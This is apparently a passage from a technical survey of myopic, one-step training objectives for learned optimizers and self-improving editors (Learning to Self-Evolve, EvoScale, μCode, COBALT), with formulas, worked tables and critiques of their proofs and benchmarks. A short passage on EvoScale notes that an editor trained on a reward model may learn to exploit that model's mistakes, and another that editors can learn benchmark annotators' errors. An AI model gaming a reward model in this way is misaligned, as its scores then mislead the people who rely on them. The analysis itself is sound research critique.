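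Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, went further and trained each model to completion for every gradient estimate, with the final loss as the objective. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). The resulting optimizer can let the loss level off or even rise partway through a run, as the patient schedule's tolerance of noise would suggest. It also must be given the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. A good time to cut the rate depends on how many steps are left.

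Persistent evolution strategies, or PES, avoid the need to finish a run before learning from it. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, run many copies of a training process, each with slightly perturbed settings, and update the settings after every short segment. The ordinary version of this method multiplies the loss in a segment by that segment's perturbation alone. PES lets the copies continue and multiplies the loss by the sum of all perturbations so far:

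$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(\sum_{\tau \le t} \epsilon_\tau^{(i)}\Big) L_t^{(i)}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\tau^{(i)}$ is the perturbation of copy $i$ in segment $\tau$, $L_t^{(i)}$ is its loss in segment $t$, $N$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbations. An early change therefore gets credit for later losses. When Vicol and colleagues repeated the MNIST schedule experiment with 5,000 steps and segments of 10 or 100, the ordinary method settled on a poor schedule and PES found the right region. PES's estimates can become noisier as the number of segments grows. The settings also change during a run, so later losses partly reflect old settings.

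Bootstrapped targets extend the horizon in another way. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner take K steps, then continue for several more to produce a target. It then trains the update rule to get closer to that target within the first K steps. On 57 Atari games, the median score rose from about 350% of human level to about 610%. Only about 30% of the gain came from the longer look ahead. Most of the rest came from changes to how the method computes the target and measures distance to it.

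*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) tunes learning rates to minimize a discounted sum of future losses. A discount factor of 0 gives an older one-step method. Results hardly changed for factors of 0.999 (a horizon of roughly 1,000 steps) and above, but got worse at lower factors.

The problem persists. *Celo* (2025) trains with PES on 50-step segments, but its runs last at most 2,000 steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that training remains biased toward short runs because every run starts again from random weights, so much of the training goes to early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method saves the lowest-loss state from a run and often resumes from it. It also has the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first, because resuming from late states alone made training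 unstable.

They then used the optimizers for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a large image collection. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained with a simple learned optimizer rose from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer. With *Celo2* (2026), a stronger learned optimizer, accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 76.4%. Imitation accounts for a substantial part of the improvement, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the longer horizon. On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the hand-designed optimizer Muon still did best. Short training runs remain in use. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) sums losses over several future steps, but each of its training epochs covers only 160 steps.

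### Limits of the comparison with text editing

A single learning rate applies to every direction at once, but an editor can change one paragraph of the instructions and leave the rest alone. Editing is therefore more like having a separate rate for each direction, and separate rates would remove the conflict in the noisy quadratic model. Text also has no measured curvature, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how often an edit that helps now interferes with later ones.

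In gradient descent, a noisy batch moves the weights, whereas a noisy score in a text loop may only mislead the selection rule. An editor can still carry noise into the next version by writing a rule to fit ten unusual questions. The selection rule can also go back to an earlier version, which the training runs here could not do.

The bias may not have the same direction in text loops. One-step tuning makes learning rates too low because small steps suppress noise, but an editor rewarded for immediate gains might equally make large edits that overfit the latest feedback. The sizes of the losses don't transfer either, because these experiments ran for hundreds or thousands of steps, while most text loops run for 25 rounds or fewer.

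Wu and colleagues also note that the bias disappears when the tuned procedure will only run for a short time, as in few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples. Likewise, one-step training does not disadvantage an editor that will make only one revision.

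## Rewriting instructions in Learning to Self-Evolve

*Learning to Self-Evolve* applies the one-step reduction to text in its simplest form. Chen and colleagues train an editor on single rewrites of a solver's instructions, then run it for 25 rounds on a database or exam subject. Accuracy on database questions reaches 67.3%, up from 62.2% with the same editor before training. But the trained editor always works inside a tree search that can abandon bad rewrites, so the gain could come from better single rewrites, from rewrites that build on each other, or from both.

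### What the editor reads and writes

The solver and the editor both start as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the solver's weights never change. Chen and colleagues train one editor for text-to-SQL on BIRD, a large collection of database questions, and test it on five databases. They train a second editor for multiple-choice questions on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and test it on ten subjects from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of a common exam benchmark.

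In each round, the editor receives a summary that includes the solver's full reasoning. The editor's own prompt includes instructions to leave the output format alone, avoid rules that fit only one question, and consider the solver's behavior across iterations. However, the editor receives only the latest version and its results, and the editor's training reward covers only one iteration.

### One rewrite as the whole episode

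When $T$ is 1, the sum of scores has two terms, $R(c_0)$ and $R(c_1)$, and the editor affects only the second. Chen and colleagues nevertheless reward the improvement, $R(c_1) - R(c_0)$.

Subtracting $R(c_0)$ looks like a change of goal, from writing good instructions to improving them. With a learned baseline, it makes no difference. Let $s$ be the starting state and let $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(c_1) \mid s]$ be the score the editor's rewrites reach on average from there. If the reward is the score after the rewrite, a perfect baseline predicts $V(s)$ and the advantage is $R(c_1) - V(s)$. If the reward is the improvement, the baseline predicts $V(s) - R(c_0)$, because the old score is already fixed when the editor starts writing. The advantage is then

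$$\big[R(c_1) - R(c_0)\big] - \big[V(s) - R(c_0)\big] = R(c_1) - V(s).$$

GRPO's group average cancels the old score in the same way. Subtracting a constant from every reward in a group lowers the mean by that constant and doesn't change the standard deviation, so switching from one reward to the other in ordinary GRPO would produce exactly the same updates.

Chen and colleagues therefore drop the group baseline and use $R(c_1) - R(c_0)$ as the advantage. The old instructions' score, $R(c_0)$, is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on the rewrite. If the old instructions score 0.55 and four rewrites score 0.50, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.64, the rewrites' advantages are −0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09.

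| Weight on each rewrite | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score, no baseline | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| New score minus old score | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| New score minus group mean | −0.08 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation | −1.57 | 0 | +0.39 | +1.18 |

The noise in the gradient grows roughly with the average square of the weights, which is 0.339 without a baseline, 0.0035 with the old score as the baseline and 0.0026 with the group mean. The old score removes nearly all the avoidable noise here because most rewrites score about the same as the instructions they started from. It works less well when the scores change a lot. If the old instructions were badly damaged and scored 0.30, almost any rewrite would be an improvement, and all four weights would be large and positive.

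### Starting states from earlier trees

Before training, Chen and colleagues run 200 loops of 20 rounds for each of the two tasks, which gives about 4,000 versions per task to practice on. They store each loop's versions as a tree, where a version's children are its rewrites. In each training batch, the current editor writes four rewrites of each of 32 versions. One pass over all 4,000 would take 125 batches and produce 16,000 rewrites.

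Picking versions at random gave a weak signal early in training, so Chen and colleagues favor those with the most room for improvement, measured as the gap between a version's score and the best score in its tree. If the best score is 0.70, a version at 0.45 has a gap of 0.25 and is picked much more often than one at 0.68, which has a gap of 0.02.

This gap contains some information about later rounds, but it affects only which instructions the editor starts from in training. In the earlier example, edit B lowered accuracy to 0.45 but made it possible to reach 0.80 later. If the tree contains that later version, the instructions produced by edit B have a gap of at least 0.35. They would appear often in training, and the editor would get good at improving them. It would still receive a negative reward for making edit B.

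A preference for low scores also selects versions that scored low by chance when the solver attempted the scoring problems. On a second attempt, their scores would tend to rise even if the rewrite had no effect. If training reuses the stored score as $R(c_0)$, some useless rewrites earn a positive reward. Averaging several answers per problem reduces this effect.

### Tree search at test time

At test time the loop builds a new tree, and a selection rule decides which version to rewrite next. Chen and colleagues use an upper-confidence rule, which favors versions that score well but adds a bonus for versions the search has hardly tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the version with the largest value of

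$$U_i = R(c_i) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of visits to version $i$, $N$ is the total number of visits, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. In the example below, $C$ is 0.1, and a version gets one visit when the editor writes it and another each time the editor revises it.

| Version | Score | Visits after round 2 | $U$ after round 2 | Visits after round 4 | $U$ after round 4 |
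|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.50 | 2 | 0.590 | 2 | 0.605 |
| V1, from the seed | 0.56 | 2 | **0.650** | 4 | 0.634 |
| V2, from V1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.537 | 1 | 0.558 |
| V3, from V1 | 0.48 | – | – | 1 | 0.628 |
| V4, from V1 | 0.52 | – | – | 1 | **0.668** |

V2 is a bad rewrite. A loop that always continues from the latest version would build on V2, but the tree search goes back to V1. Two more attempts from V1 also fail to beat it, and by then V1's bonus has shrunk so much that the search moves on to V4, even though V4 scores four points lower.

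So the search can follow up a rewrite that lowers the score, but only if the drop is small compared with the bonus. Edit B starts 15 points behind edit A. With $C = 0.1$, B would overtake A within 25 rounds only if A had about 18 visits, and most of A's own rewrites would be ahead of B in the queue. A larger $C$ would give B a better chance, but the search would also use more rounds on versions that are simply bad.

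Chen and colleagues used the untrained editor to compare the tree with a linear chain, which always revises the latest version. The tree raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 62.2% on BIRD and from 69.0% to 71.2% on MMLU-Redux. On BIRD's Card Games database, where the chain fell from 56% to below 30%, the tree recovered from a bad early rewrite because the search returned to a higher-scoring ancestor.

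The averages understate how much damage a chain can do because they use each method's best version from 25 rounds. The Card Games chain therefore counts at its early peak, but someone who deployed its latest version would have had accuracy below 30%.

A single rewrite can also do this kind of damage. In a case study in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a model kept notes for an agent that works with apps and rewrote them in full at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes. Chen and colleagues' editor also replaces the whole text each time, so it could lose accumulated advice in the same way.

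Always revising the best version so far would avoid revising one whose performance has collapsed. However, *GEPA* (2025), which presents a widely used method for improving prompts, reports that this rule often gets stuck because, once one version dominates, the remaining budget goes into failed attempts to beat it. GEPA instead records which versions do best on each problem and picks among those, with better odds for versions that lead on many problems.

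### Results

| Method | BIRD | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions, never revised | about 57 | 67.6 |
| Tree search, untrained editor | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| Tree search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editor | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| Tree search, GPT-5 as editor | 65.2 | 72.5 |
| TextGrad | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| GEPA | 62.8 | 73.0 |
| Tree search, trained editor | 67.3 | 73.3 |

The solver is the same in every row. GEPA and TextGrad use the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to write their revisions. TextGrad splits each revision into two calls, one to criticize the instructions and one to rewrite them.

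On BIRD, about half of the ten-point gain over the seed comes from the untrained editor and the search, and the other half comes from training. GEPA does about as well as tree search with the untrained editor, so the trained editor's lead over GEPA probably comes from training rather than better search.

The gains on MMLU-Redux are smaller, averaging 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because all questions about one database share its tables and columns, whereas exam questions within a subject deliberately cover different topics. Training adds nothing in professional accounting, and in business ethics the trained editor scores half a point lower than the untrained one. GEPA beats the trained editor in three of the ten subjects, by five points in accounting.

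The trained editor also helps a solver it never trained with, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on BIRD's training questions. The revised instructions raised Arctic's average accuracy from 57.7% to 64.4%, with gains ranging from 3.5 points on Card Games to 11.5 on a financial database. Chen and colleagues didn't pair Arctic with the untrained editor, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7-point gain depends on the editor's training. Even the untrained editor improved the original solver's accuracy by about 5 points.

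The more recent *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) also found that a small trained editor can beat much larger untrained ones. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write a prompt from ten examples of a solver's work. On a set of puzzles, the solver scored 51.6% with this model's prompts, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The small model's prompts also did best on a set of hard reasoning problems, but on block-stacking plans Claude Opus 5's prompts did much better, with 58.1% against 46.6%.

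### How much of the score is luck

Each figure for *Learning to Self-Evolve* is the highest of 25 scores on the same 50 problems used to guide the search. Picking the highest score favors versions of the instructions that scored well by chance. If all 25 versions were equally good and their measured scores had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about four points too high.

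In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in loops where Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores better. They scored the final versions again on 600 problems the loop never used. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection problems and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With 64 problems, the size closest to Chen and colleagues' 50, the loop's score was inflated by about 7 points more than the seed's score was.

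That figure is probably too high for Chen and colleagues' loops, because they test 25 rewrites, compared with up to 80 in Hu and Tang's, and average eight answers per problem. But averaging reduces only the randomness in the solver's output, so instructions can still score well because they happen to suit these 50 problems.

Other prompt studies find smaller but noticeable effects. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that the best of nine prompts would appear to gain a median of 2.6 points on 100 problems by chance alone. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the problems used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones.

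Comparisons between editors are more reliable than the absolute scores, because every editor benefits from the same kind of selection, but they are still noisy. Based on how often Hu and Tang report that two versions of the instructions produce different results on the same problem, a difference measured on BIRD's 250 scoring problems has a standard error of 1 to 3 points, or somewhat less when each problem is answered eight times. The 5.1-point gain from training is hard to explain by chance alone. The 2.1-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be noise, and so could the 0.3-point lead over GEPA on MMLU-Redux.

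BIRD's answer key is also unreliable. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples they checked. In the Codebase database, several answers treat whoever edited a post as its author, instead of its owner. In Formula 1, some answers leave out drivers who finished a lap or more behind the leader. An editor that gets these answers as feedback can raise the score by teaching the solver the annotators' mistakes. Chen and colleagues' instructions with the warning about post owners and last editors come from Codebase, so the editor was at least working on a distinction that some of the answers get wrong. Jin and colleagues also took a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors and re-tested 16 systems. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one.

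### Why the choice of advantage mattered

Chen and colleagues also trained an editor with GRPO's usual advantage, keeping all other settings the same. It scored 63.0% on BIRD instead of 67.3%. The untrained editor scores 62.2%, so training added only 0.8 points with GRPO's usual advantage, compared with 5.1 points with the advantage they chose.

Learning to Self-Evolve presents the result as evidence for rewarding improvement. But under GRPO, both rewards would produce identical updates, so the difference must come from how each method turns scores into weights, or from chance.

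One candidate is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to questions on which all the sampled answers earn similar rewards. Four rewrites that score 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 get the same weights as four that score 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80, even though the differences in the first group may be only measurement noise. The advantage formula Chen and colleagues use keeps the differences at their original size, so the second group has ten times as much influence on which rewrites training favors.

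The baseline itself is another candidate. With only four rewrites per group, the group mean is a rough estimate, though the old score can be further off. Baselines can also affect the outcome apart from noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of baselines that produced equally noisy gradients in a problem with three actions. With the lower baseline, most actions looked better than expected, so the learner quickly settled on whatever it had tried and sometimes chose the second-best action. With the higher baseline, it kept exploring and found the best action in every run shown.

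That result doesn't predict Chen and colleagues' finding, and may even predict the opposite. Chen and colleagues prefer starting states with a lot of room for improvement, where the old score is likely to be a low baseline. Chung and colleagues also used a different update rule, the natural policy gradient, for their main results.

Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would distinguish between the two explanations. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes this change to GRPO, but Chen and colleagues change both the baseline and the scaling in their comparison.

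### Does the editor improve its own work?

For BIRD, the experiments that bear on repeated use fill only part of a grid.

| Editor | Linear chain | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| Trained on single rewrites | not tested | 67.3 |
| Trained over several rounds | not tested | not tested |

Without results for the trained editor in a linear chain, we can't tell whether it avoids the collapses the untrained editor suffered or still causes them as often, with the tree undoing them. The tree also makes it hard to tell how much the rewrites build on each other. An editor that writes one good revision out of ten would do well with 25 attempts even if every attempt started from the seed. A simple control would be to spend all 25 rounds rewriting the seed. However, Chen and colleagues say that the best instructions they print emerged after several rounds, and the length and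 detail of the Codebase example suggest that some advice accumulated.

In Hu and Tang's loops, most of the benefit came early. The first rewrite of a one-sentence seed often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they started from. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own instructions, the first round produced at least 90% of the final gain. None of the models doing the rewriting had been trained specifically for it.

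Singhal and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their editor trained only on a single step, writing a prompt from scratch. Its skill carried over to revising prompts written by the untrained model, where it gained 9.6 points on the puzzles and 4.7 on the reasoning problems, more than either frontier model gained from the same starting prompts.

But when it revised its own prompts, it gained less than 3 points on every benchmark, whereas its first prompt had gained 16.8 on the puzzles. These scores come from separate test problems and involve no search, so neither lucky selection nor backtracking affects them. The frontier models also gained less than 3 points from revising their own work, so the small second gain shouldn't be blamed on one-step training. The first prompt may already have given that solver most of the improvement that instructions can provide. Two steps are too few to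 show whether errors build up over 25. Chen and colleagues' editor might do better at revising its own work, since it practiced on already revised instructions.

Chen and colleagues name exploration as a limitation. Training covers one step, and all exploration happens in the tree search at test time. They expect that training over several rounds could produce stronger editors, but it would take more compute and make it harder to assign credit.

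Training leaves out the tree search, so it also penalizes failed rewrites that the search would discard. This favors safe rewrites over risky ones.

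## Improving code patches in EvoScale

The tree search in *Learning to Self-Evolve* could abandon bad rewrites, so it is hard to tell how well the trained editor builds on its own work. EvoScale, a bug-fixing loop, is a clearer test because it can run without a selection rule. Zeng and colleagues trained its editor on single revisions, and its average score kept rising as it revised its own patches three times in a row. They also prove that the score never falls, but the proof applies to an ideal editor that would need only one revision.

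### How the loop runs

Each task is a GitHub issue, a report of a bug or missing feature in a code repository. A retrieval model picks the file most likely to need changing. The editor, a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-Coder, generates five patches from the issue and the file. It then generates five more from the issue, the file and the first five patches. Only the latest batch stays in the prompt, because code files already take up a lot of room.

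The prompt contains no test results or scores, so the editor has to judge the earlier patches by reading them. The editor is instructed to review each patch in turn and then write its own without copying any outright.

A selection rule is optional. When Zeng and colleagues use one, the editor writes ten patches per batch, and a reward model selects the best five to pass on. The reward model is a separate network trained on about 57,000 patches to predict whether a patch resolves its issue.

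### Two supervised stages

Before reinforcement learning, the editor learns from worked examples in two stages. In the first, a model learns to fix 1,470 issues from scratch. The target for each issue is the human fix, preceded by reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 often couldn't solve the issues, so Zeng and colleagues showed it the human fix and told it to write the reasoning as if it hadn't seen the answer.

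The second stage starts again from the original Qwen model and uses another 1,470 issues. For each issue, the first-stage model writes five patches and DeepSeek-V3 reviews them. The editor learns to produce the review followed by the human fix. Zeng and colleagues kept the two sets of issues separate because a model that had memorized the fixes would write five similar patches, leaving the editor little to correct.

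The target in the second stage is always the human fix, however bad the five patches are. The editor therefore learns to aim for a correct patch in a single revision rather than a slightly better one that a later round could finish.

### Reinforcement learning on the improvement

Zeng and colleagues replace the final-score objective with

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - R(x,y') - \lambda F(y)\big].$$

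Here $x$ is the issue, $y$ the new patch, $y'$ one of the earlier patches in the prompt, $R$ the reward model's score, and $F$ a penalty for badly formed output. The earlier patches come from the first-stage model and from a checkpoint of a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the self-improvement loop does not have to run during training.

The reward they actually used is a little different. It counts the new score twice and subtracts the average score of the earlier patches:

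$$r = 2R(x,y) - \overline{R}_{\text{old}} - \lambda F(y).$$

EvoScale's reward includes a second $R(x,y)$ because it made training more stable. The format term also includes similarity to the human fix. The supervised editor resolved 137 of 500 test issues. Training with the reward model's score alone raised this to 171 but produced more syntax errors, and training on similarity alone reached only 141. With both, the editor resolved 179.

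As with instructions, subtracting the old score cannot change which new patch is best for a given prompt, but it can reduce noise. Zeng and colleagues train with REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across a whole batch of issues rather than within a group that shares a prompt, as GRPO does. So unless the old score is subtracted, patches for easy issues look good and patches for hard issues look bad. The table shows the weights for two patches per issue, leaving out the format term and the scaling. The earlier patches average 0.8 on the easy issue and 0.2 on the hard one.

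| New patch | New score | Weight from new score | Weight from improvement | Weight from the reward used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy issue, worse patch | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Easy issue, better patch | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Hard issue, worse patch | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Hard issue, better patch | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The pure improvement reward favors the better patch for each issue. Adding $R(x,y)$ partly undoes this, and both patches for the hard issue get negative weights again. These effects average out over many samples, so they add noise without changing what the editor ultimately learns.

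In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues left out both the training on earlier patches and the improvement reward. The resulting editor wrote better first patches, but revising them did not improve them. Zeng and colleagues particularly credit the improvement reward for successful revision. Training on earlier patches seems the more likely cause, since an editor that has never seen a patch in its prompt has had no practice revising one. But the experiment removed both at once, so it can't separate their effects, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of baseline can matter in practice.

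### The proof of monotonic improvement

Let $\mathbb{Y}$ be the set of all patches and $\Phi(y)$ the score of patch $y$. The myopic policy in Zeng and colleagues' proposition always picks

$$\pi_0(y) \in \arg\max_{y' \in \mathbb{Y}} \big[\Phi(y') - \Phi(y)\big].$$

An optimal policy never lowers the score, because it can always keep the current patch. The current score $\Phi(y)$ is the same for every candidate $y'$, so the policy picks the highest-scoring patch that exists. It reaches that patch in one revision from any starting point, and later revisions can't raise the score further.

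The proof therefore doesn't need the assumption about paths along which the score never falls. As written, that assumption is always true, since the score never falls along a sequence that just repeats the current patch. It would matter only for a policy limited to small changes, and even then the option to keep the current patch would be enough to stop the score from falling.

Zeng and colleagues go on to say that the learned policy produces non-decreasing scores. That doesn't follow for a model that sometimes writes a worse patch. Suppose an editor revises one patch at a time, repairs a wrong patch with probability $p$ and breaks a correct one with probability $q$. If $c_t$ is the share of correct patches after $t$ rounds, then

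$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + p\,(1-c_t),$$

which rises only while $c_t$ is below $p/(p+q)$. With both probabilities at 10%, a starting share of 36% rises to 38.8%, 41.0% and 42.8% over three rounds. The same editor starting from 60% would make things worse. And even while the average rises, some issues get worse: in the first round the editor repairs 6.4% of the patches and breaks 3.6%.

A positive reward in training also doesn't show that an editor can keep improving its own patches, because many of the earlier patches in training come from a weaker model. An editor could ignore them, write a good patch from scratch and get a positive improvement reward every time. In a loop, where the earlier patches are its own, the same editor would make no progress after the first batch.

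### Improvement without an outside selector

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the trained editor improves its own patches. Zeng and colleagues ran it for up to four iterations. The first iteration has no earlier patches to build on, so at most three are rounds of revision. They gave the editor the correct file to isolate the editing, and averaged the results over three trials.

| Editor | Reward model selects the patches to revise | No selection |
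|---|---|---|
| Trained to fix issues from scratch | no improvement | – |
| Also trained on examples of revision | improves | little or no improvement |
| Also trained with reinforcement learning | – | improves |

The supervised editor needed the reward model to pick good patches for it. After reinforcement learning, the editor improved while conditioning on five random samples of its own. It resolved more issues, and its average score from the reward model rose at every iteration.

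The rise in the reward model's score is weaker evidence than the rise in resolved issues, because the editor was trained to increase a reward model's score and may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Zeng and colleagues noticed that choosing patches by the reward model's score became unstable as the number of candidates grew, as one would expect if some bad patches score highly. But the benchmark's own tests determine which issues are resolved, and that number also rose, so exploiting the reward model's mistakes is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

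It is less clear whether the editor repairs faults in the five patches or just recognizes the best one and writes something close to it. Recognizing the best patch could produce a large gain by itself. If each patch for an issue has a 40% chance of being correct, at least one of five independent patches is correct 92% of the time. An editor that always identified a correct one would raise the success rate from 40% to 92% in one revision without fixing anything. Further rounds would then add little, except on issues where all five patches were wrong.

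Zeng and colleagues give an example of that harder case. In the issue, xarray, a Python library for labeled arrays, raises an error when a user sums over two dimensions with a minimum count of valid values. All five earlier patches correct the calculation but leave in place the check that raises the error. The new patch removes the check. The editor's review approves all five earlier patches and never mentions the check, so the fix may have come more from a lucky sample than from criticism of those patches. In another example, two of the five earlier patches are correct, and the new patch makes the same change.

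Zeng and colleagues also compared the loop with a simpler method, which samples up to 50 independent patches from the same trained editor and selects one using a reward model or unit tests. They report that the loop, with 20 patches, used its samples more efficiently. *Learning to Self-Evolve* lacks a similar control, in which every attempt would start from the seed. Dropping the selector saves little time unless the selector runs tests. For ten patches, the loop took 16.6 seconds per issue, compared with 18.1 seconds for selection by reward model and 92.8 seconds for selection by unit tests.

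### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The main results are on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. In May 2025, the trained editor resolved 35.8% of the issues with a single patch and 41.6% with the best of 50. A 70-billion-parameter model trained by another group had reached 41.0% using 500 patches per issue.

The 5.8-point gain from 35.8% to 41.6% combines the effects of extra samples, one round of revision and a strong selector. The 35.8% result involved no revision, and the 41.6% result relied on the selector, so neither measures the loop without one. For the 41.6% result, the editor wrote two batches of 25 patches, the second by revising the first, and the selector chose from all 50. The repository's existing tests eliminated patches that broke something, newly generated tests ranked the rest, and the reward model chose among the top candidates.

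Other systems have since scored far higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July. The benchmark is also less trusted now. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

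These faults matter less when comparing the same editor's first and later patches, because a test that rejects correct code rejects it in every round. Memorization is harder to rule out, since each new batch gives the editor another chance to reproduce a fix from its training data.

### The missing comparison with whole loops

Zeng and colleagues show that one-step training can produce an editor that improves its own patches for three rounds. They left training on whole trajectories to future work, so their results don't show how much better a trajectory objective would do.

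The improvement reward would also give feedback in every round of a full loop, so the main remaining reason to train on single steps is to save computation. In training, the editor writes eight patches per prompt. Eight full loops, each with four batches of five patches, would require 160 patches, though the editor could learn from all of them. Scoring them would take little computation compared with running tests, because the reward model only has to read each patch.

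Rewarding patches for results in later rounds might matter here because the next batch depends on five patches together. Five nearly identical patches with decent scores may help the editor less than five different ones with a lower average score. When Zeng and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the editor's output is, higher temperatures gave better results over four iterations. They attribute this to the greater variety of patches. The one-step reward for each patch depends only on that patch's own score, so it doesn't encourage variety. With credit across rounds, a wrong but informative patch could be rewarded for the better patches that follow it, provided it was possible to identify which of the five had helped.

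## Repairing programs from test feedback in μCode and COBALT

EvoScale's editor works without test results, but most loops that write code run each program on a few tests and tell the editor what failed. Two groups argue that one-step training suits these loops especially well, because the editor's next program can be correct whatever it has tried so far. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called μCode based on this argument. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *Learning to Self-Evolve*) applied the argument to reinforcement learning. Both systems mostly improve on the models they start from. But the argument assumes that the editor already knows the answer and so has nothing to learn from a failed attempt.

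### One-step recoverability

In μCode's loop, the editor reads a programming problem and writes a complete program. If the program passes the public tests, the run ends. Otherwise the editor receives the error messages and tries again, up to $T$ programs in total. The last program then earns a reward of 1 if it passes the private tests, which the editor never sees, and 0 otherwise.

Whether a program is correct depends on the problem and not on earlier attempts. The best possible editor could therefore write a correct program from any history of failures. Jain and colleagues call such a task one-step recoverable, and define the property through the advantage of the optimal policy,

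$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward obtainable from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best obtainable after taking action $a$ there. Their condition is that $A^*(s,a) \le 1$ for every state and action.

Every task meets this condition as printed, because no action can beat the best one, so $A^*$ is never above zero. Chen and colleagues use the presumably intended condition, $-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0$, so a single action can lower an optimal policy's reward by at most one unit.

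Even this version always holds if a run earns a single reward, for success, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ then both lie between 0 and 1 and can't differ by more than 1. A chess game lost through one blunder also meets the definition, although no later move can repair the blunder. The condition would separate recoverable tasks from unrecoverable ones only if every round gave its own reward, since a permanent mistake could then lower the total reward by up to $T$.

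Programming does have a stronger property than the definition requires. Suppose an optimal policy writes a wrong program with rounds still left. It can write the right one next, so the wrong attempt only delays the reward by a round, and

$$A^* = \gamma - 1.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the mistake reduces the return by 0.05, and without discounting it doesn't reduce the return at all. It reduces the return by the full 1 only in the last round. Jain and colleagues set $Q^*$ equal to the immediate reward, which is correct for the last round but overstates the loss from failing earlier.

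### What a failed attempt reveals

The optimal policy in this analysis doesn't need feedback, because it can already produce a correct program for every problem. A real editor is uncertain which of several programs is correct, so part of an attempt's value is the information gained if it fails.

Suppose an editor has two attempts and can start with either a compact program or a longer one that checks its intermediate results. The compact program is more likely to be correct, but if it fails, the feedback shows only that the answer was wrong, whereas the error message from the longer program shows which step went wrong.

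| First attempt | Correct at once | Second attempt correct, if the first failed | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact program | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Program with checks | 30% | 60% | 72% |

One-step training favors the compact program, but the program with checks does better over two attempts if the discount factor is above about 0.37. The third column would be 100% in both rows for the optimal policy, so there would be no reason to prefer the program with checks.

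One-step training works only if the editor being trained can still gain about as much after one attempt as after another. Recoverability establishes this only for an editor that doesn't need feedback. *MURPHY* (2025), which trains models on several rounds of the same kind of loop, starts from the objection that two programs that fail equally badly can differ in value, because one may expose an edge case or a runtime error that makes a later fix possible. Jain and colleagues similarly write that when all the candidate programs at test time are wrong, picking the most promising one matters because it can lead to more relevant feedback. Their analysis of training doesn't account for this effect.

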